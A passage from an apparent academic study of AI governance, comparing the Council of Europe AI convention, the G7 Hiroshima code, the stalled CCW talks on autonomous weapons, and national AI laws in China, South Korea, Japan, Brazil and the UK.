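| Who checks | The other parties, and an oversight body in each country | The OECD publishes companies' reports but doesn't certify them | No international body |

### How the Framework Convention grew out of principles

In October 2020 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, endorsed five principles for AI: transparency, fairness, human responsibility for decisions, safety and privacy. It also said that companies' voluntary principles were "not adequate and sufficient tools to regulate AI" and called for a binding instrument. Ævarsdóttir (2024) recounts this history in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, her report to the Assembly on the finished draft.

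Governments had already set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible. A second committee drafted it at ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024, and ministers adopted it in May 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and several Latin American countries took part, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers. Ævarsdóttir complains that the observers could not attend the drafting sessions, and that governments settled the final compromises there too late for anyone else to analyse them.

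The treaty does well on the citation part of the attribution test. In an explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) lists the documents that negotiators took into account, including the OECD principles, the UNESCO Recommendation, the Hiroshima code and the EU's AI Act. OECD and UNESCO staff also took part in the talks. The list doesn't show which document led to which article, except for the definition of an AI system, which came from the OECD. Ævarsdóttir's committee found most of the Assembly's five principles in the draft treaty.

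### What the convention requires

The convention still calls its main provisions principles. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each state must "adopt or maintain" measures on dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. It must also make sure that people can complain to an authority about human rights violations involving AI, and that those affected by a decision get enough information to contest it. States must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life.

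Because the convention requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures, a state whose laws already cover a subject may not have to change anything. According to the explanatory report, the convention doesn't create new human rights, and governments can carry it out partly through guidance and other non-binding measures. A state could therefore meet some of its obligations with more soft law.

Some duties are also weaker than their equivalents in the AI Act. Unlike Article 50(1) of the Act, for example, the convention only requires states to "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The convention bans no use of AI, but requires each state to assess for itself whether it needs a ban or moratorium. The EU's data protection supervisor, whom Ævarsdóttir quotes, objected to this lack of red lines and warned that the treaty's general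 wording would lead states to apply it differently.

### The choice over private companies

The most disputed question was whether the convention should cover companies as fully as governments. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice. The explanatory report allows those measures to be voluntary.

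Norway chose to apply the full obligations to companies. The EU will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

Ævarsdóttir's committee called the choice a significant loophole, since private companies develop and operate many AI systems. Campaigners blamed the United States. In an open letter to the US Secretary of State, they argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should take an exemption for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. The negotiators instead let every state choose how to treat private companies, and allowed no reservations except a limited one for federal states.

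There is a reasonable case for this compromise. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and the United States might not have signed a stricter text. Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's scope makes sense only in light of where and how states negotiated it. The drafters also expected that governments that initially exempted companies would change their approach over time, and Ævarsdóttir's committee hoped that reporting and peer pressure would encourage them. Any such change will take years at best, because states have up to two years after joining to report.

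Two other exclusions are less flexible. States don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and the convention doesn't cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from the Council's work.

### Many signatures, one ratification

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026, and no other ratification had been reported by early December.

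The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member state, counts only towards the five. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not have taken effect before April 2027. An April start would not be unusually slow, since the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention had the same requirement and took just as long to enter into force, about two years and seven months.

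Once the AI convention is in force, representatives of the parties will meet to discuss how well they are carrying it out, and can make recommendations. No international court will be able to settle disputes about it, and each state will choose its own oversight body, which must be independent. On Abbott and colleagues' dimensions, the convention is high on obligation but low on precision and delegation, like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The AI convention's preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, which could add precision as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone, but states have not yet agreed on one.

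### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023, during Japan's presidency. The code is voluntary and asks organisations that develop advanced AI to look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and can't do, protect them from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content.

At first, nobody monitored whether organisations applied the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to track how they applied it, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and launched the reporting framework in February 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports. By late 2025 there were 24, according to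 Observatorio Global UDLAP, which is very few for a code addressed to developers worldwide.

Organisations describe their practices, methods and internal governance in their own words. A report covers the organisation as a whole, so it doesn't document any one model in detail. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have submitted reports, as have advisory firms and educational institutions, whose systems may pose quite different risks.

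The OECD analysed the reports in September 2025. According to its press release, reproduced in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, many organisations are developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing (red-teaming). This is better evidence of what organisations report than of what they do, and those that volunteer are probably more careful than average. Observatorio Global UDLAP considers the flexible format one of the framework's greatest strengths, since very different organisations can use it, but also sees limits in that flexibility. Free-form answers are harder to compare than test results would be.

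The OECD lists participants on its website but stresses that this is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE Project's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. In June 2026 it launched a simpler version of the reporting framework, partly to help small and medium-sized companies take part. That may bring in more reports, but it doesn't add outside checking.

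The G7 has not proposed turning the code into a treaty, and it cannot by itself make a treaty binding on companies. The code has influenced binding rules indirectly, through negotiators of the Framework Convention and the AI Act who consulted it.

### Eleven principles for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with five protocols on specific weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers.

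In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons. Another is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles also call for legal reviews of new weapons and for safeguards against terrorists acquiring them.

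Countries that disagreed about a treaty could all accept this list. Supporters could cite human responsibility as a reason for new rules, while opponents could cite the statement that existing law already applies. The principles also describe the CCW as an appropriate framework for the subject. This suited governments that didn't want a treaty, because the CCW decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

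*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) attributes the slow progress after 2019 partly to the diverging views of China, Russia and the United States. A group of European states proposed a two-part approach, which the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly endorsed in 2023. The approach would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control, and require appropriate human control and risk-reduction measures for other weapons with some autonomy. The CCW's expert group later worked on a broadly similar draft text.

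Most governments supported new rules when no single country could block a vote. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and by 166 to 3 in 2024. These non-binding resolutions called for reports and consultations, which are much easier to support than a ban. The United States voted for both, but in November 2025 it voted against a further resolution, which a General Assembly committee approved by 156 votes to 5.

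### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. The main proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

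*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and some of what he describes happened in private. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the main proposal in brackets to mark them as not agreed, and had suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

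The majority then gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. Their proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, delegates were considering a text under which they would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the parties had dropped both terms and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

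The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) points out that the decision meant states would miss the UN Secretary-General's deadline for a treaty, and names Israel as a third opponent.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. According to Løvold, the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that it had no instructions to accept any negotiations. One objection was enough under the consensus rule, so the United States didn't have to decide whether to veto the final compromise, and it is unclear whether it would have done so alone.

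### Is existing law enough?

A serious argument against new rules is that the law of war already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. Sweijs and Romansky describe the view that new norms would only divert attention and resources from applying this law. Autonomy is also difficult to define, because it depends on software and on how an army uses a weapon. A badly drafted ban could cover defensive systems that shoot down missiles faster than a person can react, or soon become outdated.

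Supporters reply that states don't agree on how the existing rules apply to such weapons. The law requires judgements about proportionality, for example, but doesn't specify how much a commander must know about a target that software will choose hours later. It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible when a weapon unintentionally attacks the wrong people. Sweijs and Romansky want rules that cover the production and spread of military AI as well as its use on the battlefield, where the law of war mostly applies. The issue is also somewhat urgent because, according to Mills, armies already use AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

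The supporters have the better argument on the need for clarification. Indiscriminate attacks were already illegal before the landmine treaty, but states still found a specific ban useful because it is easier to see whether an army has laid mines than whether each attack was proportionate. That advantage would be smaller for autonomous weapons. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for human approval, and armies keep such details secret. Sweijs and Romansky think technical checks and confidence-building measures could overcome some of this secrecy, but a treaty would probably be harder to verify than the landmine ban.

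### Why states agreed on a convention but not a ban

The Framework Convention is broader than a weapons ban but requires less of the states that join it. They can rely on existing laws, choose how to treat companies, and leave out defence. A ban on some autonomous weapons would require armies to give up weapons they may consider valuable, with no assurance that their enemies would do the same. If the Framework Convention had covered defence, it might well have failed too.

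Membership also made agreement easier. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, a month before the drafting committee first met, and China didn't take part in the negotiations. The United States did, and the choice over private companies is at least consistent with its influence. Russia and the United States both took part in the Geneva talks and opposed a mandate for binding rules.

The consensus rule gave these governments more power than they needed to protect their freedom of action. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. According to norm theory, it still had a reason to block the talks, because a widely accepted treaty would change what other states regard as normal and make even non-members justify themselves, as the United States did over its landmines in South Korea. Russia may also have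 wanted to keep the subject in a forum where it had a veto.

The evidence is mixed for Prediction 3, that clear norms against bodily harm spread furthest. States have signed a vague, mostly procedural convention but not a treaty against machines choosing whom to kill. However, 98 states supported a binding weapons instrument, far more than the 20 that signed the Framework Convention, even if we add the EU's 27 members to the signatories. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because supporting negotiations commits a state to less than signing a treaty does. The norm against autonomous weapons is also less clear than it sounds, because states disagree about what counts as human control.

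The case better supports Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of critical states, those without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose. The 98 supporters are just over half of the UN's members, well above the one-third threshold, but negotiations have not begun. The states that have not joined them include some of those best able to build and use autonomous weapons.

Which states are critical depends partly on what a treaty is for. A treaty meant to keep these weapons out of major wars could hardly work without Russia and the United States. One meant to stop them from spreading to other armies, or to stigmatize their use, might achieve something without either country. The landmine campaign took the second approach. After a CCW review conference in 1996 only tightened the existing rules on mines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and the United States never joined.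 Løvold thinks supporters of rules on AI weapons will now have to leave the CCW as well. They could negotiate through the General Assembly or a separate conference, where Russia and the United States could refuse to join but could not stop the others.

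## How did China, South Korea, Japan and Brazil use the same principles?

A national law doesn't need other countries' consent, so governments could act at home on matters they couldn't settle in a treaty. By the end of 2020, China, South Korea, Japan and Brazil had each published their own AI principles or signed up to the OECD's. The themes were much the same in all four countries, including fairness, privacy and accountability, but the binding texts that followed differ greatly.

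| | Starting principles | Main binding text | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Governance principles (2019) and ethical norms (2021) | Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and ethics review | Mostly those in existing laws, such as fines of up to 10 million yuan under the Cybersecurity Law |
| South Korea | Ethics standards (2020) | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Fines of up to 30 million won (about €21,000), suspended until January 2027 |
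| Japan | Social principles (2019) | AI Promotion Act (2025) | None for private companies |
| Brazil | OECD principles (2019) | None by the end of 2025; the Senate had passed Bill 2338 | Proposed fines of up to 2% of Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per violation |

### China's first rules came from content control

A 2017 Chinese government plan aimed to have an initial system of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, according to MERICS, a German research institute. In June 2019 a government expert committee published eight voluntary principles, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in English. Fairness, privacy and shared responsibility would fit easily into the OECD's list, but "harmony and friendliness" would not. In September 2021 the committee published six basic ethical norms and 18 more specific ones. One norm gives people the right to stop an AI system at any time. But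 the document includes no punishments or explanation of how to enforce the norms, as the introduction to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* points out.

China's first detailed binding rules on algorithms cannot have started from those norms, because the internet regulator published its draft of the rules a month before the norms appeared. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) looked for the first appearance of each of the rules' terms and duties in state media, earlier regulations and policy debates to find out where they came from. He also spoke to advisers who had helped draft the rules.

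China's rules on recommendation algorithms began with a dispute over Toutiao, a news app that chose stories for each reader automatically. In December 2016 its founder, Zhang Yiming, said the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The Communist Party's newspaper replied that month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In April 2018 the internet regulator blocked new downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The rules that took effect in March 2022 require companies to intervene manually in lists of popular topics so that they match "mainstream value orientations". The rules also let users turn recommendations off and, if an algorithm has a major impact on their rights, ask for an explanation.

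One provision protects the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and has nothing to do with content. In September 2020, a magazine reported that deadlines in food-delivery apps pushed riders to run red lights, sometimes fatally. The story caused a national outcry, and advisers told Sheehan that the drafters included the provision because of it.

China's rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, also followed public anger. In February 2019 somebody put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a television drama, and that August a face-swapping app became the most downloaded in the country. Regulators at first spoke of "deepfakes". In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, a technology company with large media interests, proposed the gentler term "deep synthesis" and described many legitimate uses. The regulator adopted both the term and its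 wider scope, so the rules cover AI-written text as well as fake videos. By proposing a milder term, Tencent may have helped to bring about a broader regulation.

Foreign ideas contributed less. Nearly all early articles on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. During consultations on the recommendation rules, one expert pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use, which resembles the public part of China's algorithm registry. But a Chinese legal scholar had called for such a registry in 2016, and Chinese authorities have long required companies to register everything from websites to construction projects. These are more likely sources for the registry than New York's directory, which covers government algorithms, while China's registry covers private ones. On Dolowitz and Marsh's scale, the foreign influence is inspiration at most.

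The registry has since become much stricter in practice. After China issued rules on generative AI in July 2023, regulators began to accept a registration only once they were satisfied that the model was safe, which made registering similar to getting a licence. Safety here includes the political content of a model's answers. A draft standard from October 2023 would have required acceptable answers to over 90% of prompts on sensitive topics, such as ideology.

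China's later rules are closer to the concerns of the OECD and the EU. Since July 2026, providers of AI companions have had to tell users that they are not dealing with a person, and to remind them again if they seem to be growing dependent, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified that year, partly because of the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

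### How ethics review made some Chinese norms binding

In April 2026, ten Chinese government departments published a set of measures that is the country's clearest case of voluntary ethics becoming a duty. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the measures a trial guideline, but they are worded as requirements. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, universities, companies and other organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee. Before a project starts, the committee or an outside service centre must review it for human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy, normally within 30 days. It can refuse approval or later suspend the work.

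The measures share some distinctive wording with the 2021 norms. The first article of each document promotes fairness, justice, harmony and safety, in that order. However, the measures don't mention the norms. They cite a 2022 government opinion on ethics in science, which supplied five of the seven principles in the measures' third article. The other two, on privacy and on controllable and trustworthy AI, match headings in the 2021 norms. An earlier draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, had accountability, another of the norms' headings, instead of privacy. The norms, which also came from the Chinese government, were therefore probably a source too, though the 2022 opinion is better documented as one.

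Geopolitechs compares this ongoing supervision with that of pharmaceuticals. The comparison seems too strong for most projects, because an organisation's own committee decides on them. Government-organised experts must also examine three kinds of project, including systems that can influence public opinion, so content control is important here too.

The measures set no fines of their own and refer to penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amendment raised the maximum fine for operators of critical infrastructure from 1 million to 10 million yuan for failures with especially grave consequences. It also added an article on AI, under which the state "improves AI ethical norms" (translation by the law firm Haynes Boone). The article puts AI ethics in a statute for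 the first time, but it only sets out what the state should support and gives companies no specific duty.

### South Korea passed a broad law with small fines

South Korea's ethics standards of December 2020 have three basic principles (human dignity, the common good and using technology for its proper purpose) and ten requirements, including privacy, diversity and transparency. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act four years later. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, recruitment and lending. Companies must manage the risks, provide human oversight and explain results as far as technically feasible. They must also tell users in advance if a product relies on high-impact or generative AI.

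Transparency and human oversight became binding for some systems. The Act authorises the government to publish ethical principles, but these as a whole remain voluntary.

The South Korean Act's definition of an AI system is close to the OECD's, with "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that affect "real and virtual environments". Its stricter duties for riskier uses resemble the EU's approach. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that South Korea left out the EU's heavy pre-launch inspection requirements and outright bans. The EU's fixed ceiling on fines for breaching most duties, €15 million, is also about 700 times South Korea's maximum fine. The Act is an example of emulation, since South Korea kept the general idea but designed its own version.

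The government also suspended the fines for at least a year. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, praised this emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other countries. AWS has an obvious interest in light enforcement, but the approach has some merit. South Korea let the duties start and suspended only the fines, so that companies could learn by trying to comply, whereas the EU postponed its high-risk duties altogether.

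Critics say South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves unclear who has which duties, and lacks procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). In December 2026, a month before the grace period for penalties was due to end, the main employers' federation asked for an extension because the detailed criteria were still not final. Small companies and start-ups also said they weren't ready (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다*). The government's AI strategy committee had decided in November to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except on defence and security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

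### Japan made cooperation the rule

Japan helped start the international discussion that the other countries later drew on. At a G7 meeting in April 2016, its government proposed shared principles for AI research. It published seven social principles for "human-centric" AI in March 2019, two months before OECD ministers adopted their own AI principles. The seven include privacy, security, and fairness with accountability and transparency, as well as education, fair competition and innovation.

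Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 is binding in form but requires little of companies. They must cooperate with government AI policy. The government investigates cases in which AI has violated people's rights and offers advice. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, by Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), describes the Act as relying on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, without penalties for the private sector. A company might still cooperate to avoid bad publicity or stay on good terms with officials. Other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, still apply to AI.

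The Act mentions transparency and warns against criminal use, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. It then directs the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Companies looking for practical rules therefore have to rely on these guidelines, which are soft law. The Act is fairly low on all three of Abbott and colleagues' dimensions.

Japan's Act shows little sign of copying. It doesn't have the EU's risk categories, and its themes are already in Japan's own principles. The Act refers to international norms, so it is fair to say they inspired it. But Japan also helped write some of the norms that its own guidelines are supposed to follow, because it led the G7 talks that produced the Hiroshima code.

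### Brazil replaced an OECD-style bill with an EU-style one

Brazil is the best case for studying borrowing, because its legislators changed which model they borrowed from. In February 2020, a member of the lower house introduced a bill that defined an AI system almost exactly as the OECD did at the time, including the phrase "human-defined objectives". It also set out principles such as transparency, security and non-discrimination. The lower house passed a revised version in September 2021. The bill was mostly a statement of principles, with few precise duties, and Brazilian digital-rights groups criticised it as too weak. In policy transfer terms, the bill copied the OECD's definition and much of its general approach.

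Brazil's Senate asked a commission of legal experts to draft a new AI bill, and their draft became Bill 2338 in May 2023. It classifies AI systems by risk, prohibits those with excessive risk, and gives people the right to have decisions explained and to contest them. Three of its bans closely follow the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which is good evidence of borrowing. Both texts ban subliminal techniques that lead people to behave harmfully, the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age or disability, and social scoring by public authorities.

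But the rights in Brazil's bill come at least partly from the country's data protection law, which already let people request a review of automated decisions. The European Commission's proposal gave affected people no comparable rights. The data protection law had itself followed the EU's GDPR, so the EU influenced the bill through both that law and the Commission's proposal. The bill combines foreign and domestic models, and a few of its provisions are nearly copies.

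Brazil's Senate passed Bill 2338 in December 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk provisions. The lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025, so almost six years after the first bill, Brazil still had not turned its principles into a general AI law. The change of model doesn't explain all of that delay, since the lower house passed the simpler bill in 2021 and it still didn't become law.

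### Did domestic pressure matter?

Prediction 2 is that late adopters of a norm act in response to other states, without domestic pressure. They can still have domestic motives. For example, a government may promote AI to help its own industry even if no campaigner, company or scandal forced it to act.

| | Degree of borrowing | Main domestic reasons for acting |
|---|---|---|
| China | Inspiration from abroad; closer borrowing from its own earlier texts | Content control, then public outcries |
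| South Korea | Emulation | Industrial policy, with some public concern |
| Japan | Inspiration | Industrial policy and public unease |
| Brazil, first bill | Copying | A legislator's initiative |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 | Combination, with some copying | Criticism of the first bill |

The evidence is strongest for China, where Sheehan can connect particular events to particular articles of the rules. Journalists, academics and companies all changed the text, and Sheehan rejects the view that China's leaders dictated it from above. But the government accepted pressure from a magazine's readers much more easily than from organised workers, and the police detained delivery workers who led strikes over the same complaints.

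In South Korea, industrial policy seems to have mattered more. CEPA notes that the Act comes with tax breaks and research funds for national AI companies. Under amendments in force since July 2026, public bodies are to consider AI products first when they buy, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The headline refers to the Act as the world's second such law, which suggests that international status was also attractive. The country also had AI scandals, such as the one in early 2021, when a chatbot called Iruda insulted minorities and turned out to have learned from private messages. But when a wave of sexual deepfakes caused outrage in 2024, the National Assembly responded most directly by toughening the law on sexual offences, three months before it passed the AI Basic Act.

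Japan comes closest to what norm theory expects of late adopters. The government argued for its bill by saying that the country was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were uneasy about the technology. General unease is weaker pressure than an organised campaign, and the Act explicitly refers to international norms, so both fit the theory. But concern about being behind in AI suggests competition more than a wish to follow other governments' ethics.

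These cases give prediction 2 little support, but they can't refute it, because none of the four governments is really a late adopter. Far fewer than a third of states have passed general AI laws, and China's first rules came before the EU's. Finnemore and Sikkink expect domestic pressure to matter most at that early stage. A test would need countries that legislate after many others have done so.

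### Has the Brussels effect appeared?

The domestic origins of these laws would matter less if the EU's example were the main force behind them. In August 2022, long before the AI Act was final, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) tentatively forecast that parts of the Act would spread in both of the ways Bradford describes, through companies and through foreign laws.

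For companies, the argument depends on what it costs to make two versions of a product. If compliance requires a fundamental choice early in development, offering a separate version for other markets means maintaining two systems, and selling the European version everywhere may be cheaper. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected an effect for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, but thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also expected only some duties to spread this way, such as those on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity.

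Nobody can test most of this forecast until the high-risk duties start. Companies don't yet have to make a compliant version for Europe, so they have none to sell elsewhere. The forecast also depended on the EU being able to write and enforce well-crafted rules, and the missing technical standards have made that less certain.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to follow the EU because it had copied European laws before, but they noted that its existing AI rules left less room to do so. China has continued to regulate AI mostly one use at a time. South Korea adopted the idea of risk-based duties without most of the EU's procedures. Brazil's bill is much closer to the EU's text, but the Senate's vote didn't make it law.

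CEPA's survey, from around 2025, likewise found that the Act was "inspiring few others". Among larger economies, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Peru had two AI laws that echoed the EU's, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Norway was incorporating the Act itself, but as a member of the European Economic Area it has much less choice than Brazil. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) found that general AI laws mostly take a risk-based approach but disagree on which systems are high-risk, which suggests that the approach has spread further than the EU's version of it.

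Wider copying of the Act might not have served the EU's own aims. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) argue that the Act protects fundamental rights only to a limited extent, because the EU built it on product-safety law. The more widely the EU's model spreads, the more widely this weakness spreads with it. This complicates Bradford's theory, in which EU rules spread partly because they are strict. A country could copy the strict procedures for testing a product and still give little protection to people the product treats unfairly. The danger would be greatest where data protection law and courts are weak, because Europeans would rely on these to fill the gaps.

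Almada and Radu's main example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. They thought the convention could make up for the AI Act's limits on rights, but feared that the EU's position in the negotiations would make it another way to spread the Act's approach. The final treaty only partly confirms their fear. It has no list of high-risk products and no conformity assessments, but because the EU applies it to companies through the AI Act, it adds less to European law than it might have. Its weakest point, the choice it gives countries over how to cover private companies, may have come more from American pressure than from the EU.

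Another criticism is that the Brussels effect is the wrong model for AI. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) compares it with experimentalist governance, a theory by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In that theory, governments facing the same uncertain problem try their own solutions, watch each other's results and copy selectively, without anyone setting the rules for everyone. Their policies may become more alike over time, or stay different if conditions differ.

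Crum thinks the AI Act fits this better for two main reasons. First, the GDPR dealt with a familiar problem, privacy, while the risks of AI are much harder to specify in advance. Regulation can also help AI companies by making people trust their products. Second, much of the Act is procedural and open-ended, which makes it less useful as a finished global standard. He presents this view as likely, since it was too early to measure the Act's influence directly.

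The national cases support half of his argument. South Korea and Brazil borrowed selectively, and China took ideas from American debates while its relations with the United States were worsening. There is much less evidence that governments learn from each other's results, and so far they have mostly been able to compare texts. South Korea hasn't imposed a fine under its new law, the EU's high-risk duties haven't started, and Japan's law has no penalties to evaluate.

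## Why did some AI principles never become law?

The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada each published AI principles and then proposed to make some of them binding. All three have capable regulators and independent courts, but by the end of 2025 Canada's bill had lapsed in Parliament, Australia had dropped its proposal, and the UK had repeatedly delayed its own. In December 2026 a senior British minister opposed any dedicated AI law.

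### The UK's five principles

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper from Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, set out five principles for regulators to apply:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision

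The UK government expected existing regulators, such as those for medicines, data protection and finance, to apply the principles in their own fields, and it didn't want a new regulator for AI. *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (Nuthi, 2023) describes the aim as rules proportionate to the risks of each sector's use of AI. The plan also included a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators work together to see how the rules affect new products.

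The white paper said the government expected to legally require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles after a trial period, when Parliament had time. Regulators would have had to consider the principles but could have given other concerns more weight. Companies would have had no new duties. The government also kept the option of dropping the idea if regulators managed well without it.

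In February 2024 the UK government, responding to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left the paper's principles voluntary. It asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April and gave them £10 million to build expertise. It accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, once the risks were better understood.

Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, had already introduced his own bill, which would have created an AI authority and required it to consider the five principles, copied almost word for word. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for a general election later that month. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. A bill like this rarely becomes law unless the government finds time for it in the House of Commons, and neither the Conservatives nor Labour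 did.

### Labour's delayed bill

Labour won the July 2024 election with a different plan. Its manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. A 2025 act made creating such images an offence, but the bill on powerful models didn't appear. Press reports in early 2025 attributed the delay partly to ministers' wish to align with the new Trump administration. Ministers then considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which brought in a separate dispute between technology companies and the creative industries.

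The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposed a narrower option, a short bill on frontier safety that would build on developers' voluntary commitments. Parliament would leave details such as thresholds and reporting formats to a competent authority. The institute didn't want that authority to be the government's AI testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, because becoming a regulator could damage the testing body's standing as an independent source of technical advice.

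In October 2026 the UK government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Two months later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He took this position while other officials were warning of serious risks from AI, according to *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

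Reynolds's concern has some basis. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The UK is a smaller market than the EU, so it has less of the power Bradford thinks a country needs to impose its rules on foreign companies. But the strength of the objection depends on what the law would require. Large developers already have to publish and follow safety frameworks in California, so a British law with the same requirements would give them little reason to leave. Britain could also lose access to models without passing any law. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

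The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, prefers an international agreement. The UK takes over the G20 presidency in January 2027, and he wants world leaders to ratify a global deal on AI at the summit in Manchester, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The G20 can't make law, so its members would need a treaty or national legislation to make such a deal binding. The UK still hasn't ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention.

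### Do existing regulators fill the gap?

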